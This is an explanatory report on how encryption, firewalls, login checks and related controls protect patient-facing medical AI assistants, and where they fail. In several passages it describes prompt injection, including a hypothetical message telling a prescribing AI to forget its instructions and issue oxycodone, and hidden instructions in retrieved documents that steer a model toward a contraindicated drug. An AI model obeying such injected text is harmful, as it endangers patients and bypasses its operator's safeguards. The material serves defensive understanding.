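# Encryption, firewalls and other security controls against criminal attacks on medical AI, and their limits

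## How a patient-facing medical AI system works and who attacks it

Patient-facing medical AI is software that patients use directly, such as a chatbot that discusses symptoms, an assistant that explains lab results, or a service that renews prescriptions. Most of it runs on a large language model, an AI model that reads and writes text. The rest of the system is ordinary computing, such as a website, a login page, databases and servers, which companies protect much as a bank would, with encryption, firewalls, passwords and backups. In 2026, several of the largest technology companies began inviting patients to connect their medical records, which made it urgent to know whether those tools can also protect a medical AI system from criminals.

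Verily, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, released an assistant in late 2025, and others followed in early 2026. On 7 January, OpenAI announced a section of ChatGPT where users could connect medical records and wellness apps (*Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026). Four days later, Anthropic announced Claude for Healthcare, which includes record connections for paying US subscribers. Later that month, Amazon gave its Health AI to members of One Medical, the primary-care company it owns, and in March it began extending the service to other US customers. Microsoft opened a waitlist for its version on 12 March (Gross, Hames and colleagues, *Introducing Copilot Health*, 2026).

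In January, OpenAI counted more than 230 million people a week asking ChatGPT about health. By July the count had passed 300 million, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Microsoft's consumer products answer well over 50 million health questions a day, according to its *Copilot Health*. These figures include people who have not connected a health record. Those who have are probably a much smaller group, since Microsoft speaks of "thousands of people" who helped test Copilot Health before its wider preview. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, reported for the Pew Research Center that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful.

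### The path of one message

Suppose a woman who takes lisinopril for her blood pressure gets a lab result showing high potassium and asks a health assistant whether she should worry. Lisinopril can raise potassium, so a good answer depends on her medication list as well as her question. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) models a typical system of this kind, and Amazon has described its own in some detail. Together they give a fair picture of where her message goes.

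A patient types a message in an app or on a website. Her phone may keep a copy of the conversation, which anyone who holds the unlocked phone or has installed malware on it can read. The company's web server receives the message and attaches it to her account.

The company stores data for checking her password, and after she logs in, her phone holds a token, a small piece of data that keeps her signed in. The system can't distinguish her from a thief who has the password or the token, so the thief gets her past conversations and any records she has connected. Amazon requires a second proof of identity at login. OpenAI offered one as an option at its January launch.

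The next component is the orchestrator, the program that coordinates the others. In Nagaraja and Bahsi's model, it parses the request, plans the steps, calls other programs, writes the text that goes to the language model, and stores intermediate data. Amazon splits this work among several AI agents (programs that can take actions as well as produce text). A core agent talks to the patient, sub-agents handle particular tasks, "auditor" agents review conversations in real time, and "sentinel" agents watch the system as a whole. The patient never sees the orchestration, but it has the widest reach of any part of the system. The orchestrator needs permission to fetch records, search documents and send requests, so an engineer who administers it, or an intruder who takes it over, may be able to do the same.

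The orchestrator gets the potassium result from the health record. A hospital or clinic holds the original record, which clinicians and administrators can open. Consumer assistants mostly reach it through an intermediary: b.well for ChatGPT, HealthEx for Claude and Copilot Health, and a health information exchange for Amazon. According to Fortune's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare and expands life science features* (2026), a HealthEx user verifies her identity and connects the logins of her patient portals, the websites where hospitals show patients their records. Claude then retrieves only the portions relevant to each question. ChatGPT instead syncs connected data to OpenAI's systems. If the user disconnects a source, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but any data already in a conversation stays until she deletes that conversation. One lab result can therefore end up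 in several places, each with its own staff and weaknesses.

An assistant's access to the record also changes over time. In January OpenAI kept ChatGPT Health in a separate space and promised that health information would never flow from there into other chats. It then found that people with access held more than 70% of their health conversations outside that space. Since July ChatGPT has been able to use connected records in any conversation, after asking permission, or without asking if the user has chosen "always allow". This is more convenient, but it also means the record can be reached from more conversations.

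Many systems also have a store of documents such as treatment guidelines and drug information. Before the model answers, the orchestrator finds passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. Much of this material is public, so a thief gains little by copying it. The greater risk is tampering by people who can write to the store, and these may include strangers if it draws on outside websites or databases.

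The language model then receives the question, the lab result, the medication list and the retrieved passages as a single block of text. Many health apps rent the model from another company, so that company's servers receive the text too. Encryption does not necessarily prevent that company from reading it. In *The health AI agent rush*, Christakis compared five consumer products and found that all of them encrypt stored and transmitted data, but none in a way that prevents the provider from reading health conversations. For four of the five products, the provider described limits on staff access vaguely or not at all. The model's files are also stored on a server, and anyone who can alter them can alter the answers that every patient gets.

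The system also writes logs as it runs. Engineers use them to find faults and security staff use them to investigate break-ins, so both groups can usually read them, and sometimes an outside logging company can too. If the logs include whole conversations, they are in effect a second medical record, which may well be less protected than the first. Nagaraja and Bahsi divide the system into eight zones, one of them for logging. They treat any flow of data between zones as a possible route of attack and assume that flows within a zone are safe. The second assumption is optimistic, because an intruder inside the orchestrator could move freely within it.

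Finally, the reply goes back to her phone, often through a guardrail, a filter that checks what goes into or comes out of the model. The system may also take action. Amazon's assistant can pass a prescription renewal request to a One Medical clinician, while a pilot in Utah lets an AI system handle renewals itself.

### What security means, and the usual tools

Security specialists aim to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that data stay secret from people with no right to them, so an employer cannot read a worker's HIV test result. Integrity means that data and programs stay unaltered. If someone deletes a penicillin allergy from a record, the assistant may tell the patient that amoxicillin is safe. Availability means that the service works when people need it, for instance when a patient with diabetes opens the assistant at two in the morning for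 her sick-day insulin instructions.

Companies' security promises deal mostly with privacy, but people in online medical communities worry more about wrong answers and unsupervised decisions than about leaks. In *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 6,514 Reddit discussions of these concerns from 14 medical communities. About 32% of the discussions raised human oversight of the AI and about 30% raised clinical safety, while about 7% raised security vulnerabilities of any kind and under 2% raised personally identifiable information. These communities include many clinicians, and fewer than a fifth of the discussions concerned patient-facing AI, so the shares may not hold for patients in general.

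The standard controls, which organisations use on computer systems of every kind, are these:

- Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read them, whether the data are at rest (in storage), in transit (crossing a network) or, more rarely, in use (while a computer works on them).
- A firewall allows or blocks network traffic according to set rules.
- Network segmentation divides a network into parts, so that an intruder in the billing computers cannot freely reach the patient records.
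- Login checks establish who is asking, and multi-factor authentication demands a second proof besides the password, such as a code on a phone.
- Least privilege gives each person, program or AI system only the access its task needs.
- Patching installs the fixes that software makers release for known flaws.
- Logging keeps a history of who did what, so that staff can notice an intrusion and trace it.
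- Backups are spare copies from which an organisation can restore data that an attacker has destroyed or locked.

### Who attacks, and what they want

Criminals attack medical systems mainly for money, and records are the most obvious thing to steal. A date of birth or a diagnosis can't be cancelled after a theft the way a bank cancels a card number. Thieves can sell records, use them to impersonate patients, or bill insurers for care that nobody received. *SoK*, a survey of security research on healthcare AI (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), cites a US health fraud case in which prosecutors charged 193 people, 76 of them doctors, nurse practitioners and other medical professionals, over schemes that caused $1.6 billion in actual losses. The case is evidence that false claims pay and that the fraudster may be a licensed insider, but not that anyone has used data from an AI assistant this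 way.

Consumer assistants are an attractive target because they gather medical records, wearable data and private conversations in one place. Christakis warns that one breach could affect users in dozens of countries at once. This is plausible for chats but less so for connected medical records, because the companies currently let users connect them only in the United States.

Other criminals want a ransom and may have no interest in AI. They use ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's data or systems until it pays. Chang and colleagues describe them getting in through known flaws in common hospital software, operating systems as old as Windows XP, or deceptive emails to staff. An AI service that depends on the affected computers stops working too.

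Attackers may also want controlled drugs, such as opioids, to misuse or resell. A chatbot that only talks cannot supply them, but a system that renews prescriptions might, if its rules cover such drugs and someone finds a way around those rules. Nayan and colleagues found Reddit users worried about a hypothetical attack on the Utah system, in which a person tells the AI to forget its instructions and prescribe oxycodone with unlimited refills. The attacker in such a case may be a real patient with a real account, so a login check would not stop them. Chang and colleagues also list patients among the possible attackers, for example those who falsify their own data to move up a surgery waiting list.

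State spies pose a different problem from criminals. They may want one politician's diagnosis or years of undetected access, and they have the money and patience to get past defences that would send a thief looking for an easier victim. Accidents are a separate category because no one intends them. For example, an engineer leaves a database open to the internet, or a model outputs a made-up dose. An accident can give criminals an opportunity, but the number of accidents doesn't measure the number of crimes.

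Researchers also break into these systems, or copies of them, to report the flaws, and most of what is known about attacks on medical AI models comes from their work. Their experiments show that an attack works under certain conditions, but provide much less evidence of what criminals actually do. Of the studies that Chang and colleagues surveyed, 43.8% dealt with inputs altered to fool a model and only 8.2% with the availability of AI models, which is mainly what ransomware gangs attack. Researchers need a new method to publish a security paper, so they have less reason to study old methods that still work for criminals.

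### Three kinds of attack

Nagaraja and Bahsi sort the threats by what the attacker manipulates. Conventional attacks target the computers around the AI through stolen passwords, intercepted traffic or unauthorised access to a database. The standard security controls were developed in response to these attacks.

Adversarial attacks exploit how the model learns or processes inputs. An attacker might corrupt the training data (data poisoning), or alter a medical image so slightly that a radiologist notices nothing odd but the model changes its diagnosis. Some of these attacks require more access than an outsider normally has. Chang and colleagues consider tampering with the model itself generally out of reach for cybercriminals because it requires control of the model, though a criminal who first broke into the server by conventional means would have that control.

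Conversational attacks use language, and the best known is prompt injection, text written to make a language model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. The attacker can type it into the chat or hide it in a document that the system will later retrieve. Nagaraja and Bahsi give the example of a hidden instruction in an outside source that leads the model to recommend a drug the patient must not take. An attacker can do this without breaking a password or a cipher.

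Any of these methods can serve any criminal aim. A prompt can threaten availability, for example, by making the model generate text endlessly, which can tie up the servers and shut out other patients. Attackers can also combine methods, such as using a stolen password to plant a document that alters the model's output.

### How much protection is sufficient

No system that strangers can reach over the internet is perfectly safe, and patients don't need it to be. Paper files weren't perfectly safe either, and hospitals lost some of them. Residual risk, the risk that remains once the controls are in place, is a more useful standard than perfect safety. Protection is sufficient if this risk is acceptable for what the system is allowed to do. Risk combines how likely an attack is to succeed with how much harm it would do, and Nagaraja and Bahsi score attack paths by multiplying the two.

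The same flaw can therefore be tolerable in one product but not in another. If one manipulated conversation in ten thousand gets past the safeguards of a chatbot that answers general questions and holds no records, the usual result is a bad answer to the person who manipulated it. In an assistant with access to records, the same failure rate could expose somebody's psychiatric history. In a service that issues prescriptions on its own authority, it could let someone obtain drugs and try again every day. Consumer products already cover much of this range. Athni (2026), in *Big Tech and the Rise of Consumer-Facing Health AI Assistants*, describes some that mainly interpret information, others that help patients find care, and others that bring in clinicians to review the AI's output.

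Limiting what a system may do can therefore protect patients as much as another layer of encryption. Amazon sends renewal requests to a human clinician, who can refuse a request that results from a manipulated conversation, provided they actually read it. OpenAI runs extra checks when an action ChatGPT is about to take in another connected app could disclose health information, and may ask the user to confirm some sensitive actions.

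Patients are badly placed to judge what is acceptable. Christakis found that none of the five companies had published a detailed security architecture or submitted to independent verification. Microsoft has an outside certificate for Copilot Health under ISO/IEC 42001, but it covers how the company builds, governs and improves its AI, so a patient could not learn from it who can read her potassium result.

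## What encryption protects and what it leaves exposed

The companies in Christakis's comparison can read their users' encrypted conversations because they hold the keys. How well encryption protects a patient therefore depends on who holds the key at each point along her message's route.

### Keys and the three states of data

An encryption program combines readable data with a key, which is a long secret number, to produce text that looks random. Only someone with the right key can reverse the process. The method is public. The most widely used one, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), uses the same key to scramble and unscramble data. Its shortest keys are 128 bits long, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys. A thief testing a trillion every second would need around 10¹⁹ years to try them all.

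A patient's phone and a company's server have to agree on a shared key over a network where other people may be listening. Public-key methods solve this problem. The server has a public key, which anyone may know, and a private key, which stays secret. In RSA, the best-known of these methods, the public key contains the product of two prime numbers. In a simplified example, the server picks the primes 3 and 11 and publishes their product, 33, along with the exponent 3. To send the number 4, a phone computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The server raises 31 to its private exponent, 7, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private exponent. Real keys use primes of about 300 digits, and nobody has published a practical way to split their product with today's computers.

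Websites and apps combine both methods in Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind addresses that begin with "https". According to *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), the two computers first agree on encryption methods, and the server usually proves its identity with a digital certificate. The computers then use public-key mathematics to establish a shared key, and a cipher such as AES uses that key to encrypt the conversation. A similar combination can protect stored files. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) describes encrypting a file with AES, then encrypting the AES key with RSA and sending it along with the file. Anyone who breaks the RSA key can therefore recover the AES key.

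Encryption offers a different guarantee for data at rest, in transit and in use:

- At rest, someone who obtains the disk or the backup without the key can't read the data.
- In transit, someone who intercepts the traffic can't read it and, with TLS, can't alter it unnoticed. The protection ends when the data reach the server.
- In use, even a person who controls the computer can't read the data while a program works on them.

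### Detecting changes

Encryption that only hides data doesn't stop an attacker from changing it. Some ciphers flip bits of the message in a pattern that depends on the key. If an attacker flips a bit of the encrypted text, the same bit flips in the decrypted text. The standard computer codes for "6" and "4" differ by a single bit, so an attacker who knew where a lab result was in the message could change a dangerous potassium level of 6.1 to a normal 4.1 without being able to read either. TLS prevents this by attaching a check value that depends on the key, and the receiving computer rejects any message whose check value doesn't match.

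Hashes and digital signatures detect changes in stored data. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file, and changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash. A hospital can save the hash of a lab report today and check the report against it next year. But computing a hash takes no key, so an intruder who can replace both the report and the saved hash can change the report without the check detecting it.

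A digital signature closes this gap by combining the hash with the signer's private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. AI companies can sign model files this way. A signature doesn't hide a document's contents or prove that they are true.

### Who can read one message

The patient who takes lisinopril and asks about her high potassium sends a message that changes state several times. Details differ between companies, but a typical system handles it like this:

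| Where the message is | Scrambled? | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| On her phone | Yes, while the phone is locked | Anyone who can unlock the phone |
| Between her phone and the company | Yes, in transit | Her phone and the company's server, which share a key |
| In the orchestrator, which adds her lab result and medication list | No | The company, and an intruder who controls the orchestrator |
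| Between the company and a separate model provider | Yes, in transit | Both companies |
| In the language model | No | Whoever runs the model |
| In the chat history and logs | Usually, at rest | The company, and often the cloud provider that manages its keys |
| On the way back to her phone, as part of the reply | Yes, in transit | The company's server and her phone |

The company has to decrypt the message before an ordinary language model can answer it. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers whose relations it learned from ordinary writing. Good encryption removes every pattern the model could use, so an encrypted "potassium 6.1" looks as random as an encrypted "good morning". A guardrail that checks the answer for dangerous advice also needs readable text.

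The phrase "end-to-end encryption" can mislead patients who use chatbots. In a messaging app, it means that only the people in a conversation can read the messages, not the company that carries them. With a chatbot, the company is one of the two ends, so it can read the messages. Microsoft (2025) applies the phrase to ordinary TLS connections between users and chatbots.

### A stolen disk, a stolen password and a false record

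Encryption at rest protects stored data from someone who steals the disk, as long as the company manages its keys properly. If a burglar takes a disk of patients' chat histories from a company's data centre, but the company encrypted the disk with AES and kept the key elsewhere, the burglar can't read the chats. This protection fails if the key was on the same disk, or if the thief takes a laptop that is switched on and unlocked.

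The same encryption does not protect against a stolen administrator password. The database automatically decrypts a patient's history for anyone logged in as an administrator, so a thief with the password doesn't need to break AES. The company can limit the damage by encrypting the most sensitive fields separately before they reach the database, as Eisele did in an example with patient records. A thief with a database administrator's password then sees only encrypted diagnoses. But the application that displays those diagnoses needs the key, so a thief who takes over the application can still read them.

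Encryption does not protect against a record that was false before it was sent. Suppose someone with a clinic's login enters a potassium level of 4.1 when the lab measured 6.1. The clinic's computer sends the number over TLS, the check value matches because nobody altered the message on the way, and the assistant tells the patient that her potassium is normal. If the clinic signs its records, the signature is also valid. An encrypted link protects a falsified treatment guideline or a malicious instruction just as it protects an accurate lab result.

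### What message sizes and timing reveal

Someone without the key can still learn about encrypted traffic from side channels, which are information leaked by how a system behaves, such as the size and timing of its messages. Chatbot traffic is particularly informative because most chatbots stream their replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. TLS hides the text, but the encrypted version is as long as the original plus a constant, so an observer can see a sequence of sizes and pauses that depends on the reply. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used the lengths of individual tokens to reconstruct many chatbot replies.

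McDonald and Bar Or, both at Microsoft, asked the simpler question of whether an observer could tell what a conversation was about. They chose one topic, whether money laundering is legal, and generated 100 ways of asking about it. They asked a chatbot each version 100 times, mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded the encrypted replies. They then trained three kinds of classifier to recognise the topic from packet sizes and timing, and tested them on 20 phrasings not used in training. They repeated the process for 28 models from major providers.

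The researchers' measure of accuracy reaches 100% for a classifier that catches every target conversation without a false alarm, and they put random guessing at 50%. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. The lowest score was 71%, for one of Amazon's Nova models, and Google's Gemini models scored between 82% and 84%. These models are now old, but streaming is still common.

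A real attacker would face far more unrelated conversations than the test contained, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to a case in which about one conversation in 10,000 concerns the target topic. For 17 models, they projected that an attacker could identify 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms.

That projection deserves caution because the figures are consistent with a test on only about 2,300 unrelated conversations per model, a fifth of the total. In a test that small, a single false alarm changes the result drastically. It would mean about four false alarms in every 10,000 conversations, for at most one correct detection. For OpenAI's o1-mini, the projected share of correct alarms falls from 100% to 10.5% when the attacker tries to catch half of the target conversations instead of a fifth, and one false alarm is enough to explain that drop. The experiment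 is good evidence that the topic leaks, but it is too small to show how reliably someone could pick out one patient among thousands. McDonald and Bar Or also acknowledge that real traffic may be messier. However, their classifiers improved with more data, and they expect longer conversations to reveal more.

They tested three fixes:

- Adding random text of varying length to each piece of the reply lowered the accuracy score from 97.5% to 92.9% for GPT-4o mini on Microsoft's servers.
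- Sending tokens in groups of five lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8% for GPT-4o mini on OpenAI's servers, though it worked much better for most other models they tried.
- Injecting fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3% for the same OpenAI model, and typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

OpenAI and Microsoft adopted the random text, Mistral added something similar, and xAI also deployed a protection. Microsoft considers the remaining risk on its own servers no longer practical. That is plausible for this attack, even with a score of 92.9%, because in the main tests a model with a score of 93.4% produced almost entirely false alarms once the attacker tried to catch one target conversation in ten. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* collects several studies of other side channels, including one in which attackers extracted confidential text from a data store that a model used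 to speed up its predictions.

For most patients, this is a smaller danger than a stolen password. The observer has to be on the same Wi-Fi or control part of the network, needs a classifier trained for each topic, and learns only the topic. Microsoft's experiment did not include a medical topic. But the topic alone can be sensitive, as when a teenager asks about abortion on her family's network or an employee asks about HIV at work. Microsoft suggests avoiding very sensitive topics on untrusted networks or using a VPN, which hides the traffic from the local network by sending it through another company's server.

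### Protecting data while a model uses them

Engineers have two ways to keep a patient's message secret from the people who run the computer. The first is confidential computing, which uses protected hardware. The processor encrypts everything it writes to memory with keys that stay inside the chip, so the machine's administrator can't read the data. The chip can also sign a statement about which software it is running, which is called attestation. A patient's app can check this statement before sending her question. The model still works on readable text, but only inside the protected hardware.

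In October 2025, Jalen Chuang and colleagues published *TEE.fail*, an attack on Intel and AMD chips that encrypt memory. They placed a device between a server's processor and its memory to record the traffic between them. The chips encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data written to the same location always produces the same encrypted text. The researchers used these repetitions to extract secret keys, in some cases from fully updated machines. Their equipment cost under $1,000, according to The Hacker News (2025), compared with earlier estimates of around $170,000.

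The stolen keys included some that chips use to sign attestations. With these, an attacker could run an AI model outside the protected hardware and still pass the attestation check, even for Nvidia's AI chips. A patient's app would then send her question to a machine whose owner could read it.

The attacker needs physical access to a server, which rules out most criminals working over the internet. But confidential computing exists largely so that customers don't have to trust the people who run the servers, and some of those people have physical access. AMD announced no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) because it had never designed this protection to withstand physical attacks. Intel plans no fix either, according to SC Media. Confidential computing is still useful against a remote intruder or a snooping off-site administrator,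 but a company also needs locks, cameras and staff it can trust to protect against a technician in the server room.

Homomorphic encryption, the second approach, allows computation on data without decrypting it. The toy RSA key from earlier shows how this can work. It encrypts 2 to 8 and 4 to 31. Without knowing the private key or learning the original numbers, a computer can multiply 8 by 31 and divide by 33, which leaves a remainder of 17. The owner of the private key decrypts 17 to get 8, the product of 2 and 4.

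RSA allows only multiplication on encrypted numbers, but newer schemes allow addition too. In principle that is enough to run a language model, which mostly multiplies and adds numbers. The patient's phone would encrypt her question, the company would run its model on the encrypted question without being able to read it, and only her phone could decrypt the answer.

Computing on encrypted data is slow. Encrypted numbers take up far more space than ordinary ones, and in the common schemes each operation adds a little random error, which the software must periodically clear with a slow extra step. Any operation other than addition and multiplication needs an approximation. Research prototypes have taken from tens of seconds to several minutes to run a small language model over a short passage, which is hundreds to many thousands of times longer than the fraction of a second the same model needs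 without encryption. Chatbots are a hard case because they run the whole model again for every token of a reply. A small model that classifies a single scan is more realistic, since it runs once and a hospital may be able to wait for the result.

Complete secrecy would also reduce safety, because staff at the company could not review a conversation in which the assistant recommended a dangerous dose, or notice attempts to manipulate it.

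### Code-breaking with AI in 2026

All of these protections assume that attackers can't break the mathematics, and in 2026 AI systems became good at looking for weaknesses in it. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme and a candidate for a US standard. HAWK is meant to resist quantum computers, which could break RSA if anyone builds a large enough one, and it had survived two years of expert review. The model Claude Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who was not an expert in this type of cryptography, found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000.

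For HAWK-256, a small version of the scheme, the expected work of recovering a private key fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended. The HAWK team confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme on 29 July, according to The Hacker News (2026). No one had deployed HAWK, so no patient lost protection.

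The same model also made the best attack on a weakened form of AES 200 to 800 times faster. This form has 7 rounds of scrambling, while real AES with a 128-bit key has 10. The faster attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, which is impossible in practice. Anthropic also reports that the model had earlier found programming errors in several major encryption software libraries. Such errors are probably more useful to criminals than the AES attack. They can expose data even when the mathematics is sound, though software makers can fix them with a patch.

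The result that sounds most relevant to hospital encryption came in September, when Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896, a 270-digit challenge number. Ivezic (2026) recounts in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that Weis used Claude to adapt existing software to idle graphics chips (GPUs). The job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing, equivalent to about 1,100 chips running at once.

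Hospitals that use RSA normally have keys of at least 2,048 bits, and the difficulty of factoring a key grows much faster than its length. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit key by the same method would be about 35 billion times harder than factoring RSA-896. That comes to roughly a trillion GPU-years. Old equipment with 1,024-bit keys has a much smaller safety margin. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents at Google DeepMind found two ways in November to make attacks on such keys cheaper.

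The estimate of a trillion GPU-years holds only if attackers are limited to published methods, and better ones may exist. On 2 December, US security agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some cryptography that protects the internet. They did not say which cryptographic methods were affected.

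*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and told people to assume that the problem concerned anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two common public-key methods. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Both views may be right, since a discovery can make an attack much easier but still leave it impractical. A hospital can't currently find out how much of its safety margin remains.

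The replacements are post-quantum methods, which rely on different mathematics. According to the joint statement, the new weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. In November, Anthropic had separately reported a new attack on the kind of mathematics behind several of those standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, found that this attack would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which were already impractical. The group recommends continuing the move to post-quantum methods. It also recommends combining methods that rest on different mathematics, so that a single discovery is less likely to expose the data.

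The move to quantum-resistant encryption is more urgent for medical records because they stay sensitive for so long. A genetic test on a child born in 2026 may still matter to her and her relatives in 2090. The US National Security Agency warned in its December advisory that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later. Data in transit are the most exposed, because computers usually use elliptic curves to agree on shared keys. Records stored under AES are safer, unless RSA or elliptic curves protect the AES key.

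Recording traffic for decades suits state spies better than criminals, who have easier methods. According to IBM figures cited in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), most data breaches result from human error. Still, a gang that copies an encrypted backup today can store it cheaply until someone else publishes a way to decrypt it.

Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to post-quantum methods by the first half of 2027. A connected health assistant also exchanges data with hospitals and record intermediaries, and a link gets the new protection only when the computers at both ends support it. The change will protect what patients send from then on, but not traffic that someone has already recorded.

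## What firewalls, network segmentation and login checks can stop

A thief who logs in with a stolen administrator password sees decrypted records, however strong the encryption is. Firewalls and login checks are meant to keep that thief out by controlling who can connect to a computer and what they can do on it. They work well against strangers who try to reach a database directly, but much less well against anyone who connects the way a patient or an employee does.

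### How a firewall decides

The simplest kind of firewall is a packet filter. Computers send data over a network in small packets, each carrying the sender's address, the destination address and a port number that identifies a service on the receiving computer. Encrypted web traffic normally goes to port 443. A packet filter checks these details against a list of rules and ignores the packet's contents. NIST's 2009 *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* recommend blocking all traffic that no rule expressly allows, a policy called "deny by default".

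Suppose a hospital offers a chatbot that explains lab results. The hospital runs the web server, the orchestrator and a records database, and it rents the language model from another company. Its firewalls could check these rules from the top and apply the first one that fits:

| Rule | From | To | Port | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone on the internet | Web server | 443 | Allow |
| 2 | Web server | Orchestrator | 8443 | Allow |
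| 3 | Orchestrator | Records database | 5432 | Allow |
| 4 | Orchestrator | Model provider | 443 | Allow |
| 5 | Anyone | Anywhere | Any | Block |

If a thief at home tries to connect to the database, the attempt doesn't match rule 1, which lets strangers reach only the web server, or rule 3, which lets only the orchestrator reach the database. Rule 5 therefore blocks it, even if the thief has the database password. This protection matters because healthcare organisations do leave databases open. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study of break-ins, describes misconfiguration as a chronic source of healthcare breaches and gives the example of a data store that anyone on the internet can reach.

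A patient asks the chatbot whether a potassium level of 6.1 is dangerous. Another user sends a message written to trick the chatbot into revealing someone else's results. Both messages come from the internet and go to port 443 on the web server, so rule 1 lets them through. The table has no column for what a message means, and a packet filter couldn't read the messages anyway, because TLS encrypts them. The hospital can't delete rule 1 without shutting out its patients.

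Rule 4 lets the orchestrator send a question to the model provider, but no rule lets the answer back in. A simple packet filter would need an extra rule to admit traffic from the provider's address, and an attacker could forge packets that seem to come from there. Most firewalls now avoid this problem by tracking connections, which NIST calls stateful inspection. When the orchestrator opens a connection, the firewall records both addresses and both ports in a table, then lets through packets that belong to that connection. It drops a fake reply to a question the orchestrator never asked, because the reply matches no entry in the table.

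A web application firewall sits in front of the web server and compares the contents of decrypted requests with known attack patterns. In SQL injection, a common attack, someone types part of a database command into a box on a web page, and a badly written program runs it. The firewall can recognise the form of such a command. It can also check whether the text suits the box. NIST gives the example of a 1,000-character username, which is suspicious whatever it contains.

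A chat box is much harder to check because patients write at any length, in many languages and about almost anything. The hospital could block every message that mentions ignoring earlier instructions, but an attacker would only have to reword the request. The block would also leave a patient without an answer if she wrote that her doctor had told her to ignore earlier instructions about her insulin.

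The "AI firewalls" that some security companies sell are guardrails, not network firewalls. They often use a second AI model to estimate whether text is harmful, so they can miss an attack or block a harmless question. A network firewall applies fixed rules to addresses and ports, so it makes the same decision every time for the same connection. A hospital that buys one still lacks the other. For example, a filter for chat messages can't stop a stranger from connecting directly to the database.

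### How intruders get into healthcare networks

Verizon examined 1,438 healthcare breaches in a dataset covering October 2024 to November 2025. In 20% of the breaches, intruders got in by exploiting a software flaw. They used phishing (deceptive messages that trick people into giving up a password or running malware) in 14% and abused login details in 11%. Money was a motive in 99% of the breaches and espionage in 2%. Staff also caused many breaches by mistake, for example by sending records to the wrong person or losing an unencrypted laptop.

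Other sources rank these routes differently. In Sophos's *The State of Ransomware in Healthcare 2025* (2025), 292 healthcare organisations that had suffered ransomware attacks blamed software flaws for 33% of the attacks, malicious emails for 22% and compromised logins for 18%. The Indiana Executive Council on Cybersecurity's *IECC Annual Cybersecurity Healthcare Report* instead puts phishing and stolen passwords first in 2025. The rankings may differ mostly because the sources group the routes differently. Verizon's figures for phishing and abused logins add up to 25%, more than its figure for software flaws, and Sophos's figures for malicious emails and compromised logins add up to 40%, also more than its figure for software flaws.

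Patching closes software flaws, but slowly. Verizon found that in 2025, organisations across all industries fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those attackers are known to exploit. The median time to a full fix was 43 days, but *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) estimates that attackers now exploit a flaw, on average, a week before its maker releases a patch. The problem may have grown since Verizon's data ended, because Verizon noted early signs in 2026 that AI was helping attackers find and exploit flaws.

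A hospital's own firewall also does little to protect data held by its suppliers, and Verizon found third-party involvement in 32% of healthcare breaches. In 2025, for example, criminals exploited a flaw in Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use for tasks such as accounting, and the victims included healthcare organisations. A patient-facing AI assistant often relies on several suppliers.

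Attackers can also get in through the firewall itself. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 organisations in many industries that ransomware gangs had attacked. Among those that attributed the attack to a software flaw, a compromised login or password guessing, 38% said it started in an application or system exposed to the internet, the most common answer. A patient chatbot has to be exposed in this way. Another 21% named the firewall. A firewall is a computer with its own software flaws and administrator passwords, and whoever controls it can often reach much of the network behind it.

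### Interrupting a break-in

A gang that wants the records behind a hospital's chatbot might start by tricking a billing clerk into typing his password into a fake login page.

Multi-factor authentication can stop the gang from logging in with the stolen password, because they also need the code from the clerk's phone. In July 2026, Telekom Security (2026) described a real case in which this worked. Its analysts noticed a few attempts to sign in through Azure PowerShell, a tool for managing Microsoft's cloud services. Each looked minor, but together they formed a pattern. All of them failed because the accounts had multi-factor authentication.

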